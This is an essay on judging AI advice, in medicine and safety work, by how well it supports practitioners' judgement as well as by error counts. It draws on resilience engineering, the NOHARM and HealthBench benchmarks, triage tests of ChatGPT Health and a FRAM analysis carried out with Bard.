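# Evaluating AI advice by how well it supports practitioners' judgement

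## Two questions to ask of AI advice

AI advice is any output of an AI system that a person may use to make a decision, such as a predicted risk, a recommended treatment, a hint or a written answer to a question. Developers and researchers usually evaluate it by the number or rate of errors, which judges find by comparing the output with an answer they accept as right. Another way is to ask whether the advice helps the person who has to act on it, such as a nurse, a pilot or a safety engineer, make a better decision. An output can do well on one of these evaluations and badly on the other.

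David Woods gave an early example in *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), passing on a complaint about programs that laid out the wiring of integrated circuits. The program worked without the engineer and then stopped with five wires unplaced. The engineer had to finish the job, but did not know why the program had put everything else where it did or why the last five wires would not fit, and so had to think through the entire problem from the beginning. Nothing in the account suggests that the wiring the program had finished was wrong, so a judge counting misplaced wires could have given it an excellent score.

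Hospital warnings about sepsis can show the reverse, because a false warning may still help. Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which mortality rises by about 8% with each hour of delay in treatment, according to *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* (2026). SepsisAI, a system for intensive care, issues early warnings and, when sepsis is highly probable, stronger alerts. Its developers concede in *Improving sepsis prediction in intensive care with SepsisAI* (2024) that the warnings have a relatively high false-alarm rate. They recommend that clinicians respond to a warning by watching the patient closely for the next few hours and, if needed, investigating further. A warning for a patient who does not have sepsis counts as an error, but the nurse who goes to the bedside because of it may find a different problem that nobody had noticed.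 The developers found that a true alert followed a warning in 88.19% of the patients who did have sepsis. That is a reason to take warnings seriously, but their figures do not show how often a false warning helps staff find another problem.

The two cases raise separate questions. How often is the output wrong? And what does it do to the practitioner's judgement?

### Advice, judgement and automation

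A practitioner here is a person with training and responsibility who acts on a situation. Judgement includes framing the problem, foreseeing obstacles and side effects, finding the right questions and weighing possible answers, as well as making the final choice. Woods concluded that good advice helps a person do this work, drawing on studies from 1980 in which Alty and Coombs examined how people at a university got help with its computers. In the unsatisfactory meetings, the adviser kept control, asked for some specific facts, thought for a while and gave a solution with little explanation. The solution usually worked, but it often solved a problem similar to the user's actual one. In the better meetings, an experienced user and a specialist shared control and worked out together what the problem was.

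Advice differs from automation, where no person decides. Engineers often place systems on a scale of ten levels. At the lower levels, the computer suggests several options, ranks them or recommends one, and acts only if a person approves. Higher up, it acts unless someone vetoes the action within a set time, and at the top it acts alone. A system stops being advisory once it can act without a person's approval. Research on automation is still relevant to advice because automation changes human activity and does not merely replace it, as Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) point out in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*.

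The US Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) draws a related distinction between software that informs or influences a clinician's decision and software meant to replace or direct the clinician's judgement. A ranked list of treatments for an irregular heartbeat can count as informing. To stay outside the legal definition of a medical device, the software must also let the clinician independently review the basis for a recommendation. The agency doubts that a clinician can do this when the task is critical and urgent. It cites automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions, which can lead people to follow incorrect advice or to miss something because no prompt appeared.

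Woods had seen much the same weakness four decades earlier. If practitioners carry the responsibility but can only accept or reject what the machine offers, they may end up rejecting everything, or accepting everything because the consequences of wrongly overruling the machine are too serious. In the latter case, the advice is close to automation in practice. Whether practitioners have the time, information and authority to depart from the machine's recommendation distinguishes advice from automation.

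### Two ideas of safety

The interest in how advice affects judgement owes a good deal to an argument about what safety is. In *From Safety-I to Safety-II*, a white paper on health care, Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite (2015) use the name Safety-I for the familiar view that safety means having as few things as possible go wrong. People who hold this view wait for a failure or identify a risk, look for the cause, and remove it or put up a barrier. Hollnagel and his co-authors call this "find and fix", and they think it assumes that a system divides into parts that an investigator can study separately and that each part either works or fails. Under these assumptions, people look like the least reliable parts.

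Safety-II, their alternative, defines safety as a system's ability to function as required under varying conditions, so that as many outcomes as possible are acceptable. It starts from the observation that things mostly go right. If a task fails once in 10,000 attempts, find-and-fix investigations leave out the 9,999 successes. Hollnagel and colleagues argue that these successes happen because people keep adjusting their work to the conditions they face, and so they see people as a resource. The same adjustments occasionally combine to produce an accident, so a manager who suppresses them to prevent accidents will also lose some of the successes.

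The white paper also notes that measuring safety by its absence is odd, because there is less to count as safety improves, and a perfectly safe system would leave nothing to measure. In aviation, for example, EUROCONTROL's *From Safety-I to Safety-II* (2013), an earlier white paper of the same name, begins with 2012, then the safest year on record for airlines.

Counting the errors in AI advice similarly assumes that each statement is right or wrong, and that a judge can assess it without considering who will use it. These assumptions are quite reasonable for the maximum dose of a drug, but less so for a suggestion to move a patient to intensive care, because the value of that suggestion depends on whether there is a bed and on what the staff already know.

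Local conditions like these are why work as imagined, which is work as described in procedures and by managers and designers, differs from work as done, which is what people actually do under real constraints. *Exploring links between resilience and the macro-level development of healthcare regulation* (Øyri, Braut and colleagues, 2020) places the design of laws, quality management and official supervision under work as imagined. Hollnagel and colleagues illustrate the gap with clinical guidelines of fifty or more pages on complaints such as headache or asthma. An emergency doctor who read and applied every page for every such patient would have almost no time left for treatment.

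AI advice can have the same gap. The FDA's examples include software that matches a patient's diagnosis to current treatment guidelines. Such software could reproduce a guideline without error and still recommend something that the clinic cannot do that day. Studies of everyday work would need to measure how often this happens.

Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, disputes this account of safety, objecting that what Hollnagel calls Safety-I has little or no resemblance to anything safety engineers have done for at least 70 years. A later *Safety III* paper (2026) continues the argument and presents Safety-II as the opposite of a systems engineering approach. Its example of good existing practice is radiation therapy, where engineers analyse the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the hospital's procedures as well as the machine that emits the radiation. If Leveson is right, Safety-II's advocates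 have argued against a caricature. But the objection does not justify scoring an AI's output in isolation, because Leveson's point is that good engineers already study the whole system, including the people in it.

A more practical difficulty is that resilience is hard to measure. Iflaifel, Lim and colleagues (2020), in *Resilient Health Care*, reviewed 36 studies that applied these ideas in health care. Definitions of resilience were largely consistent, but most of the studies used qualitative methods such as interviews and observation, and the reviewers found no gold standard for studying it. Evaluators know how to count errors, although that is a cruder measure.

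### Brittleness and adaptive capacity

Resilience engineering is the study of how systems keep working when conditions differ from what was planned for. It took shape in the early 2000s, partly in response to several accidents at NASA. Hollnagel, Woods and Leveson edited an early book on it, published in 2006, and Leveson later became one of the sharpest critics of Safety-II.

"Resilience" can mean recovery after a shock or the strength to absorb one, among other things. Woods (2016), in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, uses it to mean the opposite of brittleness. Every system can handle only a limited range of conditions because its resources are finite. Brittleness is a rapid fall or collapse in performance when events push the system past that range. Adaptive capacity is the ability to adjust when this happens, and "graceful extensibility" is Woods's term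 for stretching that capacity when a surprise challenges the system's limits. For example, an emergency department does this after a mass-casualty accident when it finds new resources and changes its priorities instead of carrying on as usual until it fails.

Woods adds that systems are generally more brittle than the people in charge realise. Staff anticipate bottlenecks and fill gaps so well that managers may not see the gaps. A manager might then cut the spare time or experience that made the adjustments possible. Similarly, if experienced staff quietly correct AI advice, managers could credit the advice for the good results.

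A unit is saturated when current demands have used up its room for manoeuvre. The risk of saturation can be measured, at least in principle, by comparing the room that remains with what present and coming demands will require. Even a correct alert uses some of that room, because reading it takes attention that a busy nurse may need elsewhere.

Woods describes three ways in which adaptation breaks down:

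- Responses come too slowly to keep up with events, until the capacity to respond runs out.
- Groups work at cross-purposes, each meeting its own goals and making the others' work harder.
- People hold on to an outdated plan while evidence against it builds up, as happened before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia.

The last of these matters most for advice. In his 1985 article, Woods asked whether a machine that offers its own solution would widen a practitioner's search for explanations or narrow it further. Even accurate advice could narrow the search if it answers the wrong question.

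Brittleness is hard to detect by counting errors. In Increment's interview *Dr. David D. Woods*, Woods calls reliability a record of the past, useful only if we assume the future will resemble it. Likewise, a test set shows only how the advice did on the cases someone collected, and an unfamiliar case may lie outside them.

### Person and machine as one system

Measuring the output alone is too little. In a 1983 paper, reprinted as Hollnagel and Woods (1999), *Cognitive systems engineering*, Hollnagel and Woods argued that what matters is how well the person and machine perform together. They defined a cognitive system as an adaptive system that uses knowledge about itself and its surroundings to plan and modify its actions. A person is a cognitive system, and a person and a machine working on the same problem can form another, called a joint cognitive system. Yet Hollnagel and Dekker (2024),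 in *The ironies of human factors*, find that people are still widely seen as components of work systems, a view they trace to the mechanical analogies of Newton's time.

Woods illustrated the contrast with an imaginary computer consultant. The designer builds a machine expert and calls it effective if its solutions are usually correct. The user is left to feed it data and filter out its bad solutions, and the design supports the filtering poorly. Woods proposed instead defining the system as the person and the machine together, and calling it effective if the two do better together than either could alone.

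An invented example shows how much the two criteria can differ. Suppose a system gives recommendations in 100 cases and 10 are wrong.

- A practitioner who accepts everything ends with 10 wrong decisions.
- One who corrects 6 of the wrong recommendations, and mistakenly overrules 2 of the 90 right ones, ends with 6.
- One who corrects only 2 and mistakenly overrules 9 ends with 17.

The advice contains 10 errors in each case. The outcome depends on how well the practitioner tells good recommendations from bad, and the design of the advice can make this easier or harder, for instance by showing or hiding the evidence behind a recommendation.

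The kind of error matters as well as the number of errors. Woods and Sorkin analysed an automated monitor and a human operator as two decision makers in series. The monitor raises an alarm, and the operator checks it against other evidence before acting. They found that the monitor's output quickly becomes less useful to the operator if the monitor is biased towards or against reporting an event, even when it detects events well by itself. A designer who tunes an alarm never to miss an event may therefore leave the operator worse informed.

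### Why errors still need counting

The error count is still necessary. Hollnagel and colleagues call Safety-I and Safety-II complementary, and accept that most adverse events are simple enough for familiar methods. Many mistakes in AI advice are also simple. A wrong drug dose, for example, is wrong on any ward, and it makes sense to find it before the advice reaches a nurse.

Errors also damage judgement over time. A single false alarm that sends someone to the bedside may do some good, but a high error rate can use up the attention that any useful check depends on. *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care* (2025), a review of health professionals' views, lists frequent false alerts and the resulting fatigue among the reasons some of them distrust warning systems. Many of the medical trainees in the 2026 evaluation found sepsis alerts disruptive and unhelpful.

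The error rate of AI advice matters more when the practitioner is less likely to catch a mistake. An experienced clinician with time to examine the patient may catch much of the bad advice. A clinician who must act within seconds, or who lacks the knowledge to doubt the advice, will mostly follow it, so their decisions will be wrong nearly as often as the advice is.

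## How error counts are made and what they miss

To count the errors in AI advice, an evaluator chooses a set of questions, collects the system's answers and divides each answer into parts that can be right or wrong. Experts or another AI model then grade the parts. Many evaluators also weight the errors by severity before reporting a rate. Each step involves choices, some of which change the rate a good deal.

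### From questions to a rate

NOHARM is a medical benchmark, a fixed set of test cases with a scoring method. To build it, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, drew on 4,356 written consultations in which primary care physicians had asked a specialist about a patient. They ended up with 100 cases, ten in each of ten specialties, after altering details that could identify people. In 61% of the cases, the reviewing specialists made small changes to the recommendations or filled in missing information. These edits make a case easier to grade, but doctors often have to notice that information is missing.

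The evaluator then needs units to grade. One method is to split the answer into factual claims and check each one. "Start nitrofurantoin for five days and order a urine culture" contains claims about the drug, the duration and the test. The error rate is the number of false claims divided by the total number of claims, so anything the answer leaves out has no effect on it. Another method is to write a rubric, a list of what a good answer to that question should and should not contain. The grader can then also check for omissions.

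For the NOHARM rubrics, eight AI models proposed good and bad actions for each case, and a physician used two of the same models to help condense the 17,278 proposals to 4,249. Three physicians independently rated each action from 1 to 9. A good answer should recommend actions rated 7 or above and avoid those rated 3 or below, while those in between are uncertain. Errors are more severe the further the action's rating is from the middle of the scale, with 1 or 9 severe, 2 or 8 moderate, and 3 or 7 mild. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it so.

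To grade an answer, one AI model finds the actions in it and matches them to the rubric, and a second corrects the first. Wu and colleagues compared the resulting grades with physicians' grades on 1,410 items using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Kappa was 0.80 between the AI grader and the physicians, and 0.78 among the physicians themselves. However, *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites work by Nasser in which different models showed almost no agreement on absolute scores, although each was consistent with itself. Checking whether an answer contains a listed action is probably easier than scoring the whole answer.

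NOHARM weights mild, moderate and severe errors in the ratio 1:8:24 and combines two measures:

- Precision = weight of the appropriate actions recommended ÷ weight of all the rubric actions recommended
- Recall = weight of the appropriate actions recommended ÷ weight of all the appropriate actions in the rubric
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a rubric lists four appropriate actions. Omitting the first would be a severe error, omitting the second a moderate one, and omitting either of the others a mild one, so their total weight is 24 + 8 + 1 + 1 = 34. An answer recommends all except the first and adds one mildly inappropriate test. Its precision is 10/11, or 0.91, its recall is 10/34, or 0.29, and its F1 is 0.44. With equal weights, all three figures would be 0.75.

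Wu and colleagues chose these weights because small changes to them left the ranking of models stable. Nobody measured whether a severe error does 24 times the harm of a mild one. The weights are therefore better suited to ranking systems than to estimating how much harm a hospital should expect.

The rate also depends on what counts as an error. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), physicians reviewed 888 answers that four chatbots gave to patients' questions. They found 21.6% of Claude's answers problematic and 5% unsafe, compared with 43.2% and 13% of Llama's. Someone could quote the lower figures to reassure the public or the higher ones to criticise the chatbots.

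### What the answer leaves out

Omissions need their own count because they can do as much harm as false statements and are often more common. In the main NOHARM analysis, 24 AI systems gave advice with a potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. Wu and colleagues also scored an imaginary adviser that recommended nothing. It made no false statements, but it had a potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any of the AI systems.

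An omission is probably harder for the practitioner to notice than a false statement, since an incomplete answer can look complete. But how much it matters depends on what the practitioner would have done anyway. Many omissions in NOHARM concerned counselling and follow-up, and a physician who always arranges a follow-up visit loses nothing when the AI fails to mention it. The grader was also strict, and often marked an action as missing if the answer only implied it. Wu and colleagues accept that the harm rates describe what could happen if clinicians treated the answers as complete plans.

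Complete advice can also fail to reach the patient. In a randomised trial with 101 generalist physicians, Wu and colleagues found that participants wrote better plans with access to AI than with only conventional resources. But they often left out appropriate actions that the assistant, GPT-5.4, had suggested. If they had included everything it suggested, their plans would have scored higher than both the plans they wrote and the assistant's own answers. An evaluator who graded only the assistant would give it credit for actions that the physician never adopted.

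### An expert review from 2023

Some evaluators have used no rubric at all. Oviedo-Trespalacios, Peden and colleagues (2023), in *The risks of using ChatGPT to obtain common safety-related information and advice*, asked specialists to put questions to ChatGPT 3.5 as if they were members of the public. There were nine topics:

- using a phone while driving
- keeping children safe around water
- crowds at a street concert
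- falls among older people at home
- exercising near traffic with asthma
- talking to a colleague who may be suicidal
- working under high pressure
- sharing personal data with fitness apps
- operating heavy machinery when tired

The specialists asked whether the activity was safe and how to make it safer, then compared the answers with the research they knew. They did not calculate an error rate.

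Most of the advice agreed with the evidence or with official guidelines, but some of it was wrong. ChatGPT told people caught in a crowd crush to keep moving forward, although there is no evidence for this. It also suggested that sleepy machine operators try fresh air and physical activity, which do not cure sleepiness. Other advice was correct but of little use, such as telling people in a crush to stay upright. They would do so if they could, but by then they no longer control their movements.

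Several of the specialists' complaints were about what a reader would do with the advice. ChatGPT's advice to drivers not to text was sound, but it didn't explain that the main danger comes from looking away from the road, so a driver might conclude that choosing a song is fine. Its list for tired machine operators included both sleep and rest breaks, but no advice to find out why they were tired. A break helps someone who has worked too long at one task, but not someone who has slept too little, so an operator who picked one item could easily pick the wrong one. The answers contained 7.3 recommendations on average, in no clear order of importance.

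Some advice also didn't fit local conditions. The advice on drowning included barriers around home pools, although in low-income countries children mostly drown in open water near home. Advice to exercise indoors could make asthma worse in a house with polluted air and poor ventilation. The advice also varied with the wording of the question. ChatGPT told operators to contact a supervisor when they described themselves as "sleepy", but not when they wrote "tired" or "fatigued".

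The Safety of Work, a podcast for safety professionals, discussed the study in an episode titled *Does ChatGPT provide good safety advice?* (Provan, 2024). Provan liked the choice of questions, which a lay person or a generalist safety practitioner might really ask, and the decision to publish the full transcripts. His co-host called the study one of the first fair tests of ChatGPT in a realistic safety application, but criticised ChatGPT for apparently ordering its recommendations by how often they appear in print. The hosts concluded that AI was not yet suitable for writing safety guidelines, though Provan thought it could help an expert find things they had not considered.

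The study was weak as a measurement. The specialists generally asked each question once, and graded the answers to their own questions. They did not compare ChatGPT with a search engine or a colleague. The model is also long out of date, so its particular mistakes are a poor guide to current systems. The range of faults that Oviedo-Trespalacios and colleagues recorded is still useful, because a count of false claims would have missed many of them.

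### Rubrics that reward questions and doubt

Recent rubrics cover some of these faults. OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, contains 5,000 conversations about health. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote its 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation, and GPT-4.1 grades the answers. Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points, so an answer can lose points for harmful content and fail to earn them when it leaves something out.

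Two of HealthBench's seven themes reward behaviour that a simple answer key would not measure. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes "context seeking" as noticing that important clinical details are missing and asking for them. "Responding under uncertainty" means expressing doubt when the situation is ambiguous or the evidence is weak. Other developers have adopted the themes; *CLR-voyance* (2026), for example, applies all seven to rubrics for hospital inpatients.

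The objection that benchmarks only reward confident answers is therefore out of date. But a sentence that expresses doubt earns points under a rubric even if a busy reader would miss it, and only tests with readers can show whether they notice it. AI systems have also had difficulty with these themes. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that context seeking was still unreliable in the leading models of the time and that their worst-case performance was a third lower.

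The results by theme show why error counts should still identify the type of error. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench rubrics to grade the AI Overviews that Google shows above its search results. The clinical score is the average percentage of available points that answers earned for accuracy and completeness. The last column covers only answers whose rubric had a criterion for inaccurate or harmful content.

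| Theme | Clinical score | Answers with inaccurate or harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency referrals | 62.0% | 13.0% |
| Responding under uncertainty | 47.1% | 27.5% |
| Response depth | 36.3% | 35.4% |
| Context seeking | 35.2% | 14.3% |

The overviews earned nearly the same clinical score for context seeking as for response depth (giving the right amount of detail), but they contained inaccurate or harmful material more than twice as often in the response-depth cases. In the context-seeking cases, they lost points mostly for omissions, which a reader might need to handle quite differently from false information.

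According to *MDIA* (2026), OpenAI selected the 525 tasks in HealthBench Professional, a later version for clinicians, from 15,079 conversations. At the benchmark's launch, The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reported scores of 59.0 for GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's product for clinicians, 48.1 for GPT-5.4 without it and 43.7 for physicians' answers. GPT-6 Astra had reached 63.4 by September 2026, Vellum reported, compared with 60.9 for Anthropic's Fable 5 and 56.6 for the newer Fable 5.1. These scores are adjusted for length because, as *InclusionMed* (2026) notes, the length of a response can influence automated grading.

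AI systems can now write better answers than physicians by this measure. The measure does not test whether a physician who reads the answer makes a better decision. Only 115 of the 525 tasks include a second message, in which the clinician refines the question.

A total score can also hide a serious gap, since an answer may earn many small points and miss the criterion that matters most. *ClinConsensus*, a Chinese benchmark with 30 criteria per case, partly addresses this by giving no credit to answers that meet fewer than 10. *GAPS* (2025) makes the more basic objection that HealthBench's physicians set the weights by hand, without a transparent reason for putting one criterion above another. GAPS derives its own criteria from clinical guidelines, which makes the weights easier to trace, although a guideline may not suit the patient or the clinic.

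### The test of ChatGPT Health

A dispute over emergency advice shows the effect of these choices. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which gives health advice to the public. The next month, researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine published a test of it, which Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* describes as the first independent safety evaluation. They wrote 60 patient scenarios and asked the system how urgently each person needed care. Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* reported that the system recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. It told some patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood, to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. In another case, according to DHInsights, its explanation described the signs of early respiratory failure,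 but it still advised the patient to wait.

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) traced the 52% to 33 of 64 answers, all to variations on just four scenarios about two illnesses. Of those 33 answers, 28 concerned asthma. The test required the system to answer with a letter from A to D and did not allow it to ask questions.

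They then gave the same four scenarios to six other AI models. With the original format, the models underestimated the urgency in 17% of answers. The rate was 50% when the case was in a patient's own words and the models could answer freely, but 21% when the wording was the same and they had to reply with a letter. All the free-text answers counted as failures had advised seeing a doctor soon, which the graders marked as "within 24 to 48 hours" instead of "emergency department now". On the ketoacidosis case without laboratory results, the models' advice was typically to check glucose and ketones at once, be seen the same day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not take them.

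Across all 60 scenarios, 60% of the free-text answers gave advice that depended on something the patient had yet to check or report, and the graders had to reduce each of these answers to one letter. This might be the most helpful kind of answer for a patient who has a meter at home, because it tells them what would change the decision.

A rate that varies between 17% and 50% with the format of the answer is a poor basis for a claim about how often patients will be harmed. This variation does not show that ChatGPT Health is safe. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test the product itself, and because each format produced new answers, they could not fully separate changes in the advice from changes in how the graders scored it.

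### Errors that nobody notices

Even a reliable error count leaves out whether the user catches the error. Suppose Adviser A makes 10 errors per 100 answers and users notice 90% of them, so 1 gets through. Adviser B makes only 4, but users notice 25% of them, so 3 get through. A simple formula covers both:

**expected harm = errors × share unnoticed × severity**

If every error has a severity of 1, the expected harm per 100 answers is 10 × 0.10 × 1 = 1 for A and 4 × 0.75 × 1 = 3 for B. B's expected harm is three times A's, even though B makes fewer errors. For B to be as safe as A, its users would have to notice 75% of its errors.

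Severity in the formula must be averaged over only the errors that users miss, which may give a different figure from the average for all errors. Suppose nine of A's ten errors are obvious slips with a severity of 1, and the one that users miss has a severity of 24. The average for all ten is 3.3, which gives an expected harm of 3.3 in the formula. The true figure is 24, which makes A much worse than B. An evaluator therefore needs to know which errors people miss as well as how many.

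The share of errors that go unnoticed depends on the user's knowledge and time as well as on the AI system. The formula also leaves out the attention that A's users spend correcting nine errors in every 100 answers. Still, it shows that a benchmark score omits the share unnoticed, which has to be measured in tests with people. The count gives only the number of errors, and the rubric gives only their rough severity.

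### How good is the answer key?

Experts often disagree about which answer is right. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 physicians' judgements of whether an answer met a criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. An answer that an evaluator marks as wrong may therefore be one that some physicians would consider right.

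The physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the question was ambiguous or lacked information, compared with 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. Real medical uncertainty did not seem to cause disagreement, since the rate in those cases was 13.4%. Better questions would help, though perhaps only a little, because this difference accounted for about 3% of the variation in disagreement. The result also suggests that graders have particular trouble when a practitioner would need to ask for more information.

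Another problem is that the experts' answers leave things out. For *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (2021), Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf spent 11 months observing how managers in a US hospital's radiology department evaluated five AI tools. Most of the managers were practising radiologists. The tools estimated the age of children's bones, outlined brain tumours, looked for breast cancer in two kinds of image and sorted chest X-rays by urgency. All five had excellent published accuracy. The managers relied especially on AUC, the probability that a tool gives a randomly chosen case with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it.

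None of the tools met expectations when the department tried them on its own cases. The brain tumour tool marked part of the scalp and missed important parts of the tumour. To find out why, the managers began to compare how the tools and the radiologists reached their conclusions. The developers had trained and tested the tools on "ground truth" labels, usually the diagnoses of qualified experts. These labels captured what Lebovitz and colleagues call know-what, but not the experts' know-how, the practical skill they use to reach a diagnosis and deal with doubt. For instance, the breast ultrasound tool worked from two marked regions of an image, while a radiologist would also look at the mammogram and might order another scan or a biopsy.

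A tool can match the experts' labels and still give a practitioner little help with a doubtful case, because a label such as "benign" does not record what made the expert hesitate or what they did about it. For bone age and brain tumours, no absolute standard existed to check the label against.

However, the department discovered the problem by counting errors on local cases, comparing the tools' output with its own experts' labels, so the study is not really an argument against counting. Some of the poor results may have come from differences in patients or local standards rather than from missing know-how. The evidence also comes from one hospital in 2019 and covers tools that classify images, not chatbots that can explain their answers. *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2023), a later guide for managers, recommends looking beyond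 performance reports to the ground truth behind a tool, which seems the right lesson.

### The case for counting

Counting errors takes little work and is easy to repeat once the rubric exists. Wu and colleagues tested 45 language models and 4 clinical AI tools on NOHARM. Their trial with physicians needed 101 participants to produce 606 plans, and its dedicated assistant was GPT-5.4, which OpenAI replaced with newer models within months. Evaluators who relied only on studies with human participants would keep assessing outdated AI.

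Anyone can also put the same questions to different systems and compare the results. Even if the absolute error rates are doubtful, the rankings can be more reliable. In NOHARM, a penalty for long answers barely changed the order of the models. The evaluators also presented each case in ten further versions, with changes that should not have affected the advice, and all the models did worse on them. A physician who sees only one version of a case cannot discover this.

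The strongest reason to count errors is that many users cannot catch them. Oviedo-Trespalacios and colleagues point out that checking safety advice takes expertise that lay people lack, and that ChatGPT's wrong answers sounded as confident as its right ones. Newer systems can have the same fault. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots rated their confidence as high in 95.6% of answers, including all 23 in which they underestimated an emergency, so the ratings would not have warned users of those errors. When users notice none of the errors, a severity-weighted error count comes close to measuring the expected harm.

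## Work as imagined, work as done and advice that fits local conditions

Work as done differs from work as imagined partly because procedures are usually written for a practitioner who has the staff, equipment and time for a task and is doing only that task. On many days, at least one of these conditions is not met.

Sujan, Slater and Crumpton (2025), in *How can large language models assist with a FRAM analysis?*, give the example of a hospital radiologist who must both sort new scan requests by urgency and write reports on scans already taken. Time spent on one job delays the other. A radiologist halfway through a complex report may want to finish it before looking at new requests. A procedure that requires radiologists to sort requests promptly leaves them to resolve this conflict. Missing resources force similar choices. If no porter is free, a nurse can wait, or can take the patient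 to the scanner and leave a colleague alone with the other patients.

Written protocols leave out much of what practitioners do. *From FRAM Guidelines to Reality* (Luijcks, Marang-van de Mheen and colleagues, 2025) compared a Dutch hospital's protocol for delirium, a state of sudden confusion, with what six staff members said they did. In the interviews, staff described 33 activities. Ten came up in only one interview each, and seven of those ten were not in the protocol. The ten included reducing a patient's medication, informing the family and reporting to the patient's general practitioner after treatment.

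### Why AI advice might describe imagined work

A language model learns largely from text such as procedures, guidelines and textbooks, but much of what practitioners know about getting through a shift is not written down. *Hivemind* (2026), a proposal for sharing such knowledge within organisations, says that some people hide what they know, but more often they are too busy to put it into words or work in places with few informal conversations. If so, an AI system could learn the official version of a job in detail but little about how people adapt it.

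This hypothesis may be wrong, because practitioners do write about real work, in incident reports, online forums and published interviews, and researchers have spent decades describing it. A model may have learned from all of these. The hypothesis therefore needs testing. If it is right, AI advice will leave out steps that everyone on the ward takes for granted and will treat departures from procedure as mistakes, and an evaluator can check for both.

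The practitioner may also make up for the gap. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), a paper on how people and language models exchange meaning, argues that a user's unspoken knowledge lets them ask good questions and spot errors in the answers.

### How FRAM describes work

To check either prediction, an evaluator needs a description of work as done. The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) is a way to produce one. Erik Hollnagel developed it to explain accidents, but analysts now use it mostly to study everyday work. They divide the work into functions, which are activities that people, machines or organisations carry out, and draw each function as a hexagon whose corners stand for its six aspects. The table applies these aspects to taking a patient from the emergency department to a scanner.

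| Aspect | Meaning | Taking a patient to the scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the function or what it works on | A request for transfer |
| Output | What the function produces | The patient is at the scanner |
| Precondition | What must be true before the function can begin | The patient is stable enough to move |
| Resource | What the function needs or uses up | A porter and a wheelchair or trolley |
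| Control | What guides or limits the function | The hospital's transport guidelines |
| Time | When the function must happen, or how long it may take | Before the scan slot begins |

Two functions are coupled when the output of one is an aspect of the other. *Proceedings of the 20th International Overture Workshop* (2022), a collection on formal methods in software, describes how analysts find these couplings by matching the names of one function's outputs with the names of other functions' aspects. For example, "A porter is assigned" is the output of one function and a resource for the next.

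After choosing which piece of work to study, the analyst takes four steps:

1. Identify the functions and the couplings between them.
2. Describe how the output of each function can vary, for example by being late or incomplete.
3. Work out how variations in several functions could combine.
4. Decide how to monitor and manage the variation.

The method is named for the way variations combine. Suppose a porter arrives ten minutes late, the emergency department has not had time to insert the tube for the contrast dye, and the radiographer has a full list. Each of these is ordinary, but together they could make the patient miss the slot, and an investigator looking for one person's mistake would not find it.

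In practice, many analysts don't complete all four steps of FRAM. Luijcks, Bazuin and colleagues (2026), in *Building a functional resonance analysis method (FRAM) in healthcare*, reviewed 68 studies and found that only 20 reported something from every step, while 23 never described how the functions vary. Interviews were used in 55 of the studies, but observation in only 29. People who adapt their work without thinking may not mention it in an interview, so even a published account of work as done can partly describe work as imagined.

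### Google Bard and the emergency scan

Sujan and colleagues tried the method with Google's chatbot Bard, since replaced by Gemini. They told it to act as a human factors professional and analyse emergency CT scanning in a large English hospital. Bard listed eight functions, from requesting the scan to documenting the findings, but none covered moving the patient from the emergency department to the scanner. One of the researchers, who knew the pathway, noticed the gap. When they pointed it out, Bard added three functions: requesting a transfer, assigning a porter and transporting the patient.

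The eight original functions were generic but reasonable, so a judge who checked each for errors might have passed them all. The omission of transport fits the first prediction, since everyone in a hospital knows that patients have to get to the scanner. But the researchers had asked for the "main functions", and Bard may have left transport out simply as a minor one.

The second prediction did better. Bard's answer about how the functions might vary included misjudged urgency, unclear communication and patients who did not follow instructions. Its recommendations were mostly clearer protocols and closer monitoring of whether staff followed them. Sujan and colleagues thought these points were meaningful, but that they focused on error, misunderstanding and non-compliance, when a FRAM analyst would usually look for trade-offs such as the radiologist's. Patient preparation also varies for good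 reasons, since some patients walk in, others arrive unconscious, and the emergency department may or may not have removed anything metal.

The difference affects what a manager does next. If the manager reads in the analysis that radiologists sort requests inconsistently, the obvious remedy is a stricter rule. But if the manager reads that they are trying to finish complex reports, it might be better to give the sorting to someone else for part of the day, because a stricter rule could make the reports worse.

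However, Bard gave a more realistic account of the work when the researchers asked it to criticise its own analysis as an experienced radiographer would. It added that patients may be anxious or speak little English, that radiographers are in short supply, that scheduling is less orderly than the diagram shows, and that staff often adjust the scan settings. Sujan and colleagues suggest that the model could draw on many published descriptions of work as done. This counts against the simplest form of the hypothesis, in which the model never learned how people adapt. But the model may still have learned about adaptations in general and leave them out unless someone asks.

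Another of Bard's answers suggests a reason. Acting as an independent safety expert, Bard recommended root cause analysis, the traditional search for what made an accident happen. Sujan and colleagues suspect that it favoured the approach with the most publications.

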